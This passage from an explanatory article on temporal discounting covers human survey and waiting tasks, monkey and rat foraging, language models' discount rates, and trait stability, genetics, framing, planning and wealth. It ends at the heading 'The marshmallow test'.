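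The correlation between the two measures was −0.05, so people who were impatient in the survey were no more likely to be impatient in the waiting task. The data rule out a correlation stronger than 0.2 in either direction, but narrowly fail to rule out one of −0.15, the limit George and colleagues had set in advance. The waiting task was unrelated to people's reports of how patiently they handle money, health and effort in everyday life, and the survey was related only to the reports about money.

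The study also tested whether people discount more steeply because delays feel longer to them. Participants pressed a key when they thought a given interval had passed. Someone with a fast internal clock would press too early and should also be less willing to wait. But early pressers were no less patient in either test, and the one correlation close to statistical significance was in the opposite direction. This is evidence against a fast clock being the reason some people discount more than others, but it doesn't show whether distant years feel compressed.

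George and colleagues conclude that the survey and the waiting task involve different mental processes. But the results could also reflect the task's 20-minute limit. Someone who wants as many points as possible in that time should often take the smaller reward, even if they are patient. Ignoring the pauses between choices, waiting 16 seconds for 12 points earns 0.75 points per second, while waiting one second for four points earns four. The researchers reply that participants who clearly understood the task still varied widely, but some of them may have been better than others at working out which choices earned points faster. On either explanation, researchers shouldn't substitute one test for the other.

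### Monkeys and rats

Animals have to experience the delays, and in standard choice tasks they look very impatient. A reward often loses half its value to them in a few seconds. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, suspected that the task made animals look this impatient, since evolution should not favor such steep discounting. They had four rhesus monkeys alternate between a standard choice task and a computerized foraging task, in which the animal decides when to leave a food source that is running out.

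Suppose a monkey picks berries from a bush. Successive handfuls contain 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 berries, and each takes two seconds to pick. The next bush is five seconds away. If the monkey always leaves after two handfuls, it gets 18 berries every nine seconds, or 2 per second. Leaving after three gives it 2.18 per second, and leaving after four gives it 2.15, so it should leave after three. In general, a forager gets the most food if it leaves when its rate of return at the current bush falls to the average rate it can get overall.

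A monkey that discounted steeply would stay at a bush too long. If food lost half its value with every three seconds of delay, the next handful of four berries would be worth about 2.5 berries now, while the first 10 berries from the next bush, seven seconds away, would be worth only about 2.

The monkeys in the experiment were much closer to the ideal forager. The equations for maximizing food per second, which contain no discount rate, predicted well when the monkeys would leave, whereas the discount rates from the choice task were poor predictors. A monkey that was unusually patient in one task on a given day also did not tend to be unusually patient in the other. The discount rate from the choice task was therefore not a general measure of these monkeys' patience.

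Animals may choose smaller, sooner rewards partly because they misunderstand the task. Experimenters usually add a pause after the smaller reward so that every trial lasts equally long, as Ainslie and Herrnstein did with their pigeons. Suppose each trial lasts 10 seconds, and an animal can have two units of food after one second or four after six seconds. It will get twice as much food if it always waits. But if it ignores the pause after eating, it will compare two units per second with 0.67 and choose the smaller reward. *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, a review of research on animals and people, cites many experiments in which animals ignored this pause, and suggests that they may fail to learn about it. In the wild, most of the waiting comes before the next meal, so an animal that ignores such pauses could still forage well.

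The result may not hold for every species. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, found that rats made similar errors in both kinds of task. Comparisons with people are also difficult because experimenters often keep animals hungry, while most human participants have eaten.

### Language models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The models, which neither wait for money nor spend it themselves, chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Most chose in an orderly way, and the interest rates that best fitted their choices ranged from 3.8 percent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

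Smaller models can be less orderly. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, while Qwen3-8B required more. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Qwen3-4B deadlines of one to five years. About half the time, it chose a payment due in ten years, which missed the deadline, over one due in six months. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost never made this mistake.

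Even a consistent discount rate does not necessarily reflect a time preference. A model that discounts at close to the market interest rate when choosing for a user may be giving standard financial advice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may neglect later consequences because it plans only one step ahead, which researchers could mistake for discounting.

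The rate can also change greatly when the question stays the same. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) shifted Qwen3-32B's internal activations toward either short-term or long-term answers. For a ten-year wait, the model required over 56 times as much money under the short-term shift as under the long-term one.

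## Whether discounting is a stable trait

A trait is a lasting characteristic, such as shyness, that distinguishes people across many situations. If temporal discounting is a trait, people who discount more steeply than others this year should still do so next year. Those who discount money steeply should also discount food, health and other goods steeply. A discounting test should also measure something that tests of self-control, personality, intelligence or risk preference don't already measure.

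The claim that discounting is a stable trait is about how people rank relative to each other, so it doesn't require anyone's discount rate to stay the same. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, distinguish relative stability, where people keep their rank, from absolute stability, where the average doesn't move. If three people have discount rates (k) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per day, and all three rates double within a year, the average doubles but the most patient person is still the most patient.

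### Keeping one's rank over time

Researchers measure rank stability by giving people the same test twice and correlating the scores. Kris Kirby, who designed the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, reported in 2009 that the logarithm of k correlated at about 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year. This is about as stable as a personality trait, according to *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*. Other samples have given lower figures. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people answered Kirby's questionnaire twice, about six months apart, and the correlation was 0.51.

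The best overall estimate comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (Gelino et al., 2024), which combined 39 samples and found an average test-retest reliability of 0.67 (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.72). Some of the measures were of probability discounting, the fall in an outcome's value as it becomes less likely. Reliability was higher for adults, for money and for tests repeated within a month. The average score changed little between tests, and the small change could have been due to chance.

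If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.67 between two tests means that two people picked at random will rank in the same order on both about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the tests were unrelated. This is good enough for comparing groups, but it is a weak basis for calling any one person impatient.

It also makes discounting look less closely related to other things than it is. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

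observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

Suppose the true correlation between discounting and another characteristic is 0.30. If the discounting test has a reliability of 0.67 and the other characteristic is measured perfectly, a researcher should expect to find a correlation of 0.30 × √0.67, or about 0.25. If the other measure has the same reliability as the discounting test, she should expect only about 0.20. The two would then appear to share 4 percent of their variation instead of 9 percent.

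#### Error or real change

People's rank could change between tests because they answer carelessly or because their discounting changes. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (Wölbert and Riedl, 2013) partly separates these explanations. Students at Maastricht University chose between earlier and later payments in three sets of nine questions, and could actually be paid for one of their choices. The earlier payment was due the same day in one set, the next day in another, and after two weeks in the last. Within a session, scores on any two sets correlated at 0.80 or more, so students were answering consistently. Yet when 53 of them came back five to ten weeks later, their average scores on the two dates correlated at only 0.68.

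If we correct that figure for the inconsistency within each session, it rises only to about 0.72. Random answers therefore explain little of the change, and something about the students or their situation must have differed on the second date. (Students may have tried to make their answers match within a session, in which case random error matters more than this calculation suggests.)

A person's discounting might change when their finances do. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), tested this at a Boston center that gave free tax help to people on low incomes. They could also see participants' tax records. In 2007 and 2008, visitors chose between $50 later and smaller sums sooner, and one in ten received a real payment. Among those who took part in both years, choices in the first year correlated with choices in the second at about 0.5, and the average did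 not change.

Some people's answers changed a good deal, but changes in their income, employment, family or tax refund didn't predict these shifts. Meier and Sprenger think much of the instability may be error. They estimated how erratically people chose, and judged a correlation of 0.5 to be high for answers that noisy. But tax records can miss good reasons for choosing the early money, such as an unpaid bill that week.

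For half of the returning participants, the monthly discount factors measured in the two years differed by no more than 0.025. Differences this small compound over a year, so people whose monthly factors seem stable can still value outcomes a year away quite differently from one measurement to the next. A monthly factor of 0.95 implies an annual factor of 0.54, for example, while one of 0.925 implies 0.39.

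Stable scores also don't prove that time preference itself is stable. A man who never trusts promises of payment will take the early money every year, and so will a man who is always short of cash. Rank stability shows that something lasting influences people's answers, but identifying it requires other evidence.

#### Change with age

Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, describe a well-documented decline in discounting from childhood into early adulthood. Discounting could still be a stable trait, because the average can fall while people keep their rank among their peers, just as all children grow but some are always taller than others.

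The evidence about later adulthood is less clear. Some studies found that older people discount less than younger ones, some that they discount more, and others that there is no difference. Two recent meta-analyses found that older people discount less, but by too little to matter much in practice. Keidel and colleagues suggest that the results may vary because older people differ in how much their memory and reasoning have declined. Older people with mild cognitive impairment discount more steeply.

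Income may also be part of the explanation. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) tested 596 Americans aged 20 to 80 with hypothetical sums of $150, $2,500 and $30,000. Older people discounted less, but the correlation was only 0.13, so age accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. Among people aged 35 and over, those with higher incomes discounted less (correlation 0.27), and older people discounted less only if they had low or middle incomes.

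Wan and colleagues suggest that a shortage of money causes distress, which makes people impatient, and that older people are better protected because they are emotionally steadier. In an earlier study of theirs, the age difference among people on lower incomes disappeared after they controlled for distress. But they compared people of different ages, who also grew up in different decades. Only a study that follows the same people for many years could separate the effects of aging from those of generation.

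### Whether the ranking holds across goods

In 2011 the American psychologist Amy Odum reanalyzed data from earlier experiments and found that people who discounted one kind of outcome steeply tended to discount others steeply too. She proposed that discounting might be a personality trait. A 2020 review by Odum, Becker and colleagues, *Delay Discounting of Different Outcomes*, found clear evidence of the same pattern in the wider literature. It also found overwhelming evidence that people discount other goods, such as food, drugs and sex, more steeply than money.

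People's discount rates can vary with the type of good while their rank relative to one another stays the same. Suppose Ann's k is 0.01 per day for money and 0.1 for food, while Ben's is 0.02 for money and 0.2 for food. Both discount food ten times as steeply as money, but Ben is less patient than Ann for both goods.

Researchers disagree about how strongly a person's discounting of one good predicts their discounting of others. Bailey and colleagues argued that there is little evidence that discounting generalizes in this way. *Unsparing self-critique strengthens the field* replies that they disregarded reliable correlations between discounting of money, food, health and drugs. It adds that there are good reasons to ask about money, since everyone values it and it is easy to count.

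Much of this disagreement may be about what counts as a strong correlation. The 12 percent overlap that Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales found between discount rates for chocolate and money corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. This shows that the two are related, but if we used people's rates for money to guess which of two people discounts chocolate more steeply, we would be right only about 61 percent of the time.

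Imperfect reliability lowers the observed correlation between two discounting tests. If both tests had a reliability of 0.67, an observed correlation of 0.35 would imply a true one of about 0.52. A shared format could raise the observed correlation. When a researcher asks about money and chocolate in the same way, someone who always picks the left-hand option, or who moves every answer toward the middle, will get similar scores on both regardless of their patience.

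Correlations between measures of discounting tend to be weaker when the measures differ in format as well as in the good. In the experiment by George and colleagues, people's answers to a survey about money had almost no relation to how long they would wait for points in a game. Wölbert and Riedl compared students' discount rates with their answers to a questionnaire about everyday impulsiveness. Steep discounters were slightly more likely to report that they rarely saved (correlation 0.19) and that they spent more than they earned (0.18). But students' discount rates were unrelated to how self-controlled or interested in the present they said they were.

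Discounting therefore seems to have a fairly modest general component, and a money test is most informative about decisions involving money. Odum and colleagues suggest that someone who learned to discount one outcome less might discount others less too. This is possible but doesn't follow from the correlations. Ann might be more patient than Ben about everything because she has a steadier income, in which case teaching Ben to wait for food would not make him more patient about money.

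### What twins and genomes show

If discounting depends partly on genes, it probably has a lasting component. Twin studies test for genetic influence by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, researchers attribute the difference to genes. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. For example, if identical twins' discounting scores correlated at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, heritability would be 2 × (0.50 − 0.25), or 50 percent.

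Twin studies have put the heritability of discounting, the share of variation due to genes, between 35 and 62 percent. According to *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults*, the estimate rises in early adolescence, from 30 percent at age 12 to 51 percent at age 14. These figures are for single test scores, which are partly noise. If only 67 percent of the variation in scores lasts from one test to the next, a heritability of 50 percent would mean that genes account for about three-quarters of the lasting part.

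#### The search for particular genes

A genome-wide association study looks for the genetic differences themselves. It tests millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter, to see whether people with one version tend to score higher than people with the other. The largest such study of discounting, *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025), analyzed answers to Kirby's questionnaire from 134,935 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Because many of its roughly 14 million tests would look significant by chance, it counted only results that had less than a 1 in 20 million probability of occurring if there were no real association.

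A genetic study found 11 regions of the genome associated with discounting, each with a very small effect. All common variants together accounted for 9.85 percent of the variation in discounting between people. That figure includes thousands of variants whose effects are too small to identify individually, so the 11 regions alone explain much less.

An earlier study of 23,217 people by some of the same researchers had reported a single variant, on the X chromosome. It was not significant in the larger study, even though that study included the earlier participants. Thorpe and colleagues think the original result was probably a false positive. The evidence for the new regions is stronger because the sample was larger and most of the regions had already turned up in studies of other characteristics, but they still need replication.

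Gaps like the one between about 10 percent and the twin estimates are common, and geneticists call them missing heritability. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* notes one in the earlier study too, where common variants explained about 12 percent. Genome-wide studies largely miss rare variants, which could account for part of the gap. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that common variants explain 20 percent among 5,548 children aged nine and ten, but the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the estimate is too imprecise to help.

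#### Overlap with education and intelligence

A genetic correlation measures how much the same genetic variants influence two characteristics, and whether they do so in the same or opposite directions. Thorpe and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.57 between discounting and years of education, so variants associated with steeper discounting tend to be associated with less schooling. Discounting also had genetic correlations of −0.39 with intelligence, −0.43 with household income and 0.32 with having ever taken up smoking.

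These overlaps may mean that the genetic differences behind discounting are mostly the ones that affect how well people do at school. To check, Thorpe and colleagues statistically removed the genetic variation that discounting shares with education, intelligence and executive function (the ability to direct attention and hold back automatic responses). Only 19 of 70 other characteristics that had been genetically correlated with discounting remained correlated with it.

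| Genetic correlation of discounting with | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to plan ahead | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Taking up smoking | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Body mass index | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.33 | No longer significant |

Some of the genetic influence on discounting therefore seems separate from schooling and cognitive ability, but much of it is not. The adjustment may also remove too much. If patience helps people stay in school, some genetic variation is linked to education because it affects patience, and subtracting it removes part of what the researchers wanted to study. The adjusted results were less precise, and none of the 11 regions still met the strict threshold for significance.

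#### What heritability does not show

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that genes account for, so a heritable characteristic can still change. If a stable currency made everyone in a country discount half as steeply, the heritability of discounting could stay the same. Heritability could also rise without any change in the biology of discounting. If all children went to equally good schools and all adults earned similar incomes, schooling and income would stop producing differences in discounting, and genes would account for a larger share of the differences that remained.

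Genes can also act through a person's circumstances. Suppose some variants help a boy do well at school, and as a result he gets a steady job, always has money in the bank and can easily wait for $80. His genes have influenced his discounting, but anyone else with the same bank balance might be equally willing to wait. In a twin study, this would still count as a genetic effect.

A genetic correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlation measured in people. People with schizophrenia discount more steeply than others, yet the genetic correlation between schizophrenia and discounting is slightly negative (−0.16). Thorpe and colleagues point out that correlations measured in people also reflect their environments. The study's participants were all of mainly European ancestry, and 23andMe's customers are older, better educated and better off than most Americans, so the figures may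 differ in other populations.

### Whether it differs from traits already known

A discounting test would be of little use if it only measured what self-control questionnaires already do. Kókai, Ó Ceallaigh and colleagues (2026) checked this with 8,453 Dutch adults in *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other*. Participants completed five questionnaires, on self-control, grit, impulsiveness, the ability to delay gratification and willingness to take risks. They also chose between a hypothetical €160 in one or two weeks and smaller sums a week earlier. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's δ and β.

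The researchers then used factor analysis to find groups of measures that rise and fall together. The four questionnaires formed one group, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.57 between them, and the two discounting measures belonged to another. The correlation between the two groups' overall scores was 0.045, so people who described themselves as self-controlled were hardly more patient about money than anyone else.

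Unreliable tests can't explain a correlation this low. If the true correlation were 0.30, the product of the two scores' reliabilities would have to be about 0.02, so at least one score would be almost pure noise. However, both lists of choices used one-week gaps, and people who discount a one-week delay similarly may differ more over a year.

β correlated at no more than 0.03 with any of the self-control questionnaires. This is hard to reconcile with the view of many economists that present bias is the main cause of failures of self-control, which implies that people with a low β should describe themselves as lacking self-control. However, the average β in this sample was 1.00, so these choices may have shown little present bias. The meta-analyses of present bias suggest that people show much more of it with food and work than with money.

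People may also control themselves without having to choose a later reward. Kókai and colleagues mention research suggesting that people with good self-control rely on habits and on avoiding temptation. Someone who keeps no biscuits in the house could score high on self-control without being especially willing to wait for €160.

#### Personality and intelligence

Other personality questionnaires also predict discounting only weakly. Keidel and colleagues report that large studies find small correlations between steeper discounting and higher impulsivity and extraversion. In a study of 1,252 people, the aspects of impulsivity that were related to discounting, such as acting without forethought, had correlations with it of about 0.10.

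This is compatible with the genetic correlation of 0.48 between discounting and failure to plan ahead, because a genetic correlation measures only how the genetic parts of two characteristics are related, and those parts are small. If common variants explained 10 percent of the variation in each characteristic, a genetic correlation of 0.48 would contribute only about 0.05 to the correlation between people's actual scores.

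Intelligence is more closely related to discounting than personality is. Keidel and colleagues found consistent evidence that people who score lower on intelligence tests discount more steeply, though income and education may explain part of this. People who reason well may find it easier to picture the future or to resist an immediate reward. They may also make fewer of the mistakes that Enke and colleagues found in people's answers to difficult questions, so the correlation could partly reflect how well people handle the questions rather than how much they care about the future.

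Even together, these characteristics do not predict well how a given person will discount. Ye and Liang (2026), in *Relative contributions of personality, psychosocial functioning, and executive cognition to individual differences*, tried to predict discounting in 1,193 healthy adults aged 22 to 35. They used age, gender, five major personality traits, measures of well-being such as loneliness and stress, and six tests of thinking and attention. Their best model explained about 5 percent of the variation in discounting among 240 people they had set aside to test it.

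Their study also shows that such research can easily mislead. A flexible machine-learning method explained 53 percent of the variation among the people it was fitted to, but only 5 percent among other people. Most of its apparent success came from fitting chance patterns. When Ye and Liang gave their models 257 measures instead, the predictions were still poor.

Familiar traits do not fully account for differences in discounting. Some of the variation they leave unexplained is noise, but if about two-thirds of the total variation is stable, they leave most of the stable part unexplained.

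#### Risk preference

People who dislike risk might discount more steeply because later rewards are less certain. Kókai and colleagues asked participants what sure amount would be as good as an even chance of €300. More risk-averse participants discounted money slightly more steeply, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.09, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation. Escobar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between delay and probability discounting in a much smaller study of 23 students. They note that earlier studies disagree, partly because researchers tested different populations and scored the tests differently.

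Wan and colleagues point out that people discount large sums less than small ones when the sums are delayed, but more when they are uncertain. Someone might be more willing to wait a year for $30,000 than for $150, but less willing to gamble on the larger sum. If people discounted delayed rewards only because they seemed risky, a larger sum should change both kinds of choice in the same direction. Risk probably influences delay discounting, but a test of risk preference can't replace a test of delay discounting.

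### What changes discounting in the laboratory

Even a stable trait should respond to some influences. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, for instance, patience varies with how clearly a person can foresee a reward. The strongest laboratory evidence for this comes from experiments in which people imagine their own future in detail. A participant might picture a friend's wedding six months away just before choosing between money now and money in six months.

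In 2022 Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined results from 48 articles and found that imagining future events made people more farsighted by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger when the imagined events were vivid and pleasant. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who has imagined the future will be more patient than one who has not about 62 percent of the time. Differences between people are still much larger than this shift.

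These experiments usually test people's choices during or soon after the exercise, so they show what people do when the future is vivid in their minds. They don't show whether a classroom program can make a lasting difference.

#### Framing

The wording of a choice can also affect discounting. Wölbert and Riedl cite evidence that people discount less hyperbolically when they are given the calendar date of a payment instead of the number of days until it. Another way to reframe a choice is to present it as part of a policy. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, argue that a smoker may find it easier to refuse a cigarette if she sees the decision as a sign of what she will do about later ones.

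Hyperbolic discounting implies that this should work. The woman whose k is 0.1 per day chooses $50 now over $80 in ten days. Suppose the same offer will come up every thirty days, five times in all, and she has to decide today whether always to take the $50 or always to wait.

| Offer begins | Value now of the $50 | Value now of the $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $50.00 | $40.00 |
| In 30 days | $12.50 | $16.00 |
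| In 60 days | $7.14 | $10.00 |
| In 90 days | $5.00 | $7.27 |
| In 120 days | $3.85 | $5.71 |
| All five | $78.49 | $78.99 |

She now slightly prefers to wait, although her k has not changed. The $50 is more attractive only in the first offer, and the advantage of waiting in the other four outweighs that. With four offers instead of five, she would still take the $50 each time. A change of frame can therefore make someone choose more patiently without changing how steeply she discounts, and an experimenter who saw only the choices might conclude that her k had fallen. The frame works only if she believes that today's choice will determine the later ones. If she can take the $50 today and promise herself to wait next month, only the first row of the table matters.

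#### Stress and deprivation

Experiments give the idea that stress or hunger makes people impatient less support than its popularity suggests. In *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice* (2013), Haushofer and colleagues put some of their 142 male participants through a stressful laboratory procedure. All the participants then chose between earlier and later money, either immediately or 20 minutes later. Stress made no difference to their choices at either time. This doesn't rule out an effect of longer-lasting distress, such as Wan and colleagues describe among younger people on low incomes.

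*Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (2022) reviewed the evidence on whether going without something, such as food or, for a smoker, cigarettes, steepens discounting, and found that the results vary from study to study. Several theories predict that deprivation has this effect, and Story and colleagues argued that a starving animal has good reason to be impatient. Researchers have sometimes stated the effect as fact. One possible reason for the mixed results is that hunger makes people want food sooner without making them more impatient for money, which they can't eat and may not spend until after their next meal.

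#### How averages move while ranks persist

A laboratory manipulation can have a large effect on discounting without changing how people rank relative to one another. If imagining the future made everyone more patient by exactly 0.44 standard deviations, their scores before and after would correlate perfectly, apart from measurement error.

Real people would respond differently from one another, but their ranks could still stay mostly the same. Suppose the individual effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to how patient people were at the start. About one person in five would then become less patient instead of more. If we again ignore measurement error, scores before and after would still correlate at 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89, and two people picked at random would keep their order about 85 percent of the time.

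## Discounting, planning and later life

Patient people tend to have more schooling, more money and better health than steep discounters, but this does not establish that they care more about the future. A woman may care a great deal about her old age but hardly ever think about it, or think about it every week without working out how much to save. Discounting tests measure, at best, how much people care about the future. They reveal little about how often people think about it or whether they plan for it.

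### Caring about the future, thinking of it and planning for it

In a discounting test, the experimenter states the amount and date of the later reward, so the participant can't overlook it. Nobody reminds a man looking at a jacket in a shop about next year's needs. He might give those needs almost full weight if someone asked, but he buys the jacket because he doesn't think of them.

Bartels and Urminsky (2015) argue in *To Know and to Care* that people cut their spending only if they both value the future and are aware of it. People who feel connected to their future selves value later outcomes more, but this reduced their spending only when they considered what else they could do with the money. Reminders of those other uses reduced spending mainly among people who discounted the future little or felt connected to their future selves.

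Patience alone may not be enough to make people save if they rarely think about the future when they spend. Suppose each careless purchase lowers a person's utility next year by 100 units. Ann gives next year a weight of 0.9 but thinks of it in only one purchase out of ten, so on average she takes 9 of the 100 units into account. Ben gives next year a weight of 0.5 but thinks of it half the time, so he takes 25 into account. Ann would score as far more patient on a discounting test, but Ben would probably save more.

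Planning also develops on a different schedule from patience. Steinberg, Graham and colleagues (2009), in *Age Differences in Future Orientation and Delay Discounting*, gave a discounting task and a questionnaire to 935 people aged 10 to 30. Younger adolescents took the smaller, sooner reward more often than those aged 16 and over, and said they were less concerned about the future. Planning ahead, however, kept improving into young adulthood. A 17-year-old may therefore discount much like an adult but plan less well. The study compared different people at each age and relied on their own descriptions of how they plan, so it is better evidence that the two abilities are separate than of when each matures.

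Even among adults, people who call themselves future-oriented are not always patient in a discounting test. Keidel and colleagues rate the link as low to moderate. A 2022 study, *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, found only a weak link that could have been due to chance.

People don't always keep the plans they make. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Cadena and Keys of young Americans whom survey interviewers had marked as "impatient or restless". These young people were more likely than others to drop out of high school after saying they wanted to finish, and to leave college after completing three years of a four-year degree. This looks like present bias, but some of them may have seemed restless because the interview bored them or they had trouble paying attention, so we can't tell how much the label had to do with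 discounting.

### Planning and wealth

The most detailed comparison of planning with patience comes from a survey of American households with retirement accounts at TIAA-CREF, a pension provider for university staff. In *Wealth Accumulation and the Propensity to Plan*, Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy (2002) asked why households with similar incomes end up with very different wealth. Respondents rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that they had spent a great deal of time developing a financial plan. The main analysis covered 500 households in which nobody was known to be 65 or over.

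Households that scored one standard deviation (about 1.2 points) higher on planning had roughly 20 percent more net worth, after controlling for past, current and expected income, as well as age, education, occupation, marital status and pension type.

Wealth could also cause planning, since people with more money have more to plan. To check, Ameriks and colleagues used two characteristics that wealth is unlikely to produce, how carefully people research their vacations and how confident they are in their mathematical skills. Both predicted financial planning. When the researchers used only the differences in planning that these characteristics predicted, a one standard deviation increase in planning still went with about 15 percent more net worth.

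This makes it less likely that wealth explains the whole link, but it doesn't prove that planning makes people richer. Someone who researches her vacations may also compare prices, pay bills on time and read contracts, and any of these habits could add to her savings. Ameriks and colleagues acknowledge that they compared different people and didn't observe anyone's planning change. The estimate also became smaller and less certain when they replaced self-reported retirement account data with the pension provider's records.

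#### Planners were no more patient

The survey did not find that planners discount less than other people. To measure patience, it asked people to imagine that they were 50, would live to exactly 80 and would earn no interest, and then to divide their lifetime resources between spending from 50 to 64, spending from 65 to 79, and a bequest. People who wanted more for the later years were no more likely to be planners, and they were no wealthier.

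However, this question may be a poor measure of discounting. More than 40 percent of those whose answers the researchers used gave the two periods exactly equal amounts, and most others came close. People who discount could still answer this way if their utility is strongly curved, meaning that an extra dollar is worth much less to them when they spend more. Someone who gives each year 3 percent less weight than the one before should leave about 39 percent of her spending for the later period if her utility is the logarithm of what she spends. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster, in inverse proportion to the cube of her spending, she should leave about 46 percent, which is close to an equal split. Ameriks and colleagues accept that their planning question may even be the better measure of the discount factor, but they could not test this.

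The researchers looked for other ways planning could build wealth. Planners didn't own noticeably more stocks, which had risen sharply in the 1990s, but they were more likely to spend less than they earned and much more likely to keep a detailed budget. The researchers mention a friend who found his bank balance far lower than a year before. He went through his spending, was shocked at where the money had gone, resolved to watch it more closely, and saved more.

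Budgeting by itself was associated with less wealth, probably because people also start to budget when money is short. Simply comparing people who do and don't budget could therefore give the misleading impression that budgeting makes people poor. Only the variation in budgeting predicted by vacation planning and mathematical confidence was associated with greater wealth.

In another study of how people build up wealth, Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy measured self-control. People who spent more than they thought they should had less wealth, particularly in forms that are easy to spend, as we would expect if they were present-biased. But just as many people had the opposite problem and spent less than they thought they should. A discount rate doesn't distinguish such a person from someone who saves a lot because she wants to.

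### From age 13 to middle age

Surveys like these measure patience and wealth at about the same time, so either could have influenced the other. *Adolescent Time Preferences Predict Lifetime Outcomes* (Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl, 2014), a Swedish study, avoids this problem by starting with children. It used a survey in which about 12,000 children aged 13 said whether they would rather have the equivalent of $130 now or $1,300 in five years, and then followed them in government registers for decades.

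Thirteen percent of the children preferred the $130. If they valued money in proportion to its amount, they weighted a payment five years away less than a tenth as much as an immediate one, a discount factor below 0.63 a year. As adults, the impatient children had on average less education and lower earnings, spent more time unemployed and on welfare, and were more likely to die early. Impatience was most strongly linked to how well they did in education.

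A single question is a crude test of patience because it can't separate moderately patient children from very patient ones among the other 87 percent. If patience follows a bell curve, dividing children into two groups at this point reduces any correlation with patience by more than a third, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.19. Some children may also have taken the money because nobody in their lives kept promises for five years.

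Intelligence accounts for part of the link. In a 2012 draft, Golsteyn and colleagues report that leaving out cognitive skills substantially exaggerates the role of time preference. They still found a relationship after accounting for these skills, and they conclude that it works through early investment in education, with patient children learning more at school and benefiting from it later. Boys and children of high ability gained most from being patient, especially later in life.

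If patience raises income partly by keeping people in school, researchers have to be careful about what they hold constant. Suppose patience at 13 leads a girl to stay in school for two more years, and those years raise her income. A researcher who compares her only with women who had the same schooling will conclude that patience hardly affects income, because the comparison excludes the effect that comes through schooling. Controlling for intelligence at 13 causes less of this problem, since her later schooling can't have changed her intelligence at that age.

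### Wealth in Denmark and around the world

In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) matched the results of discounting tests that used real money to administrative wealth records for a large sample of middle-aged Danes. Patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution, and the gap was stable over the years covered by the records. It remained large after the researchers controlled for education, income, school grades, parents' wealth, the person's own initial wealth, limits on borrowing and attitudes to risk.

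This evidence is stronger than most because few studies can rule out so many alternative explanations at once. The researchers think the link comes from saving, which a discount rate should affect most directly. But they measured patience after many of these people had been working for two decades. Having savings could have made some of them more willing to wait, even if controlling for earlier wealth removes part of this effect.

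*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the largest international survey of patience, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. Cohen and colleagues report that patience in this survey predicted whether people saved. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same data to compare countries. Countries with more patient populations had higher incomes, more education and more physical capital, such as factories and roads. The same was true of regions within countries and of individuals, but the link was much stronger for larger groups.

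There are good reasons to expect this pattern. Averaging thousands of answers cancels out individual errors, so a country's average is more reliable than any one person's score. People also benefit from their neighbors' patience. Someone who saves nothing still earns more in a country where other people's savings have paid for good machinery and most coworkers are well educated.

Wealth and stability could also make people patient. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people discount gains more steeply where inflation is high, which makes sense if money loses value while they wait. A country with a sound currency, reliable courts and honest banks is likely to be richer and to give its people more reason to wait for a payment. Rae made a similar point in 1834. The comparison of 76 countries can't separate these effects, so although it had many more participants, it is weaker evidence than the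 study of Swedish children that patience makes people prosper.

### The marshmallow test

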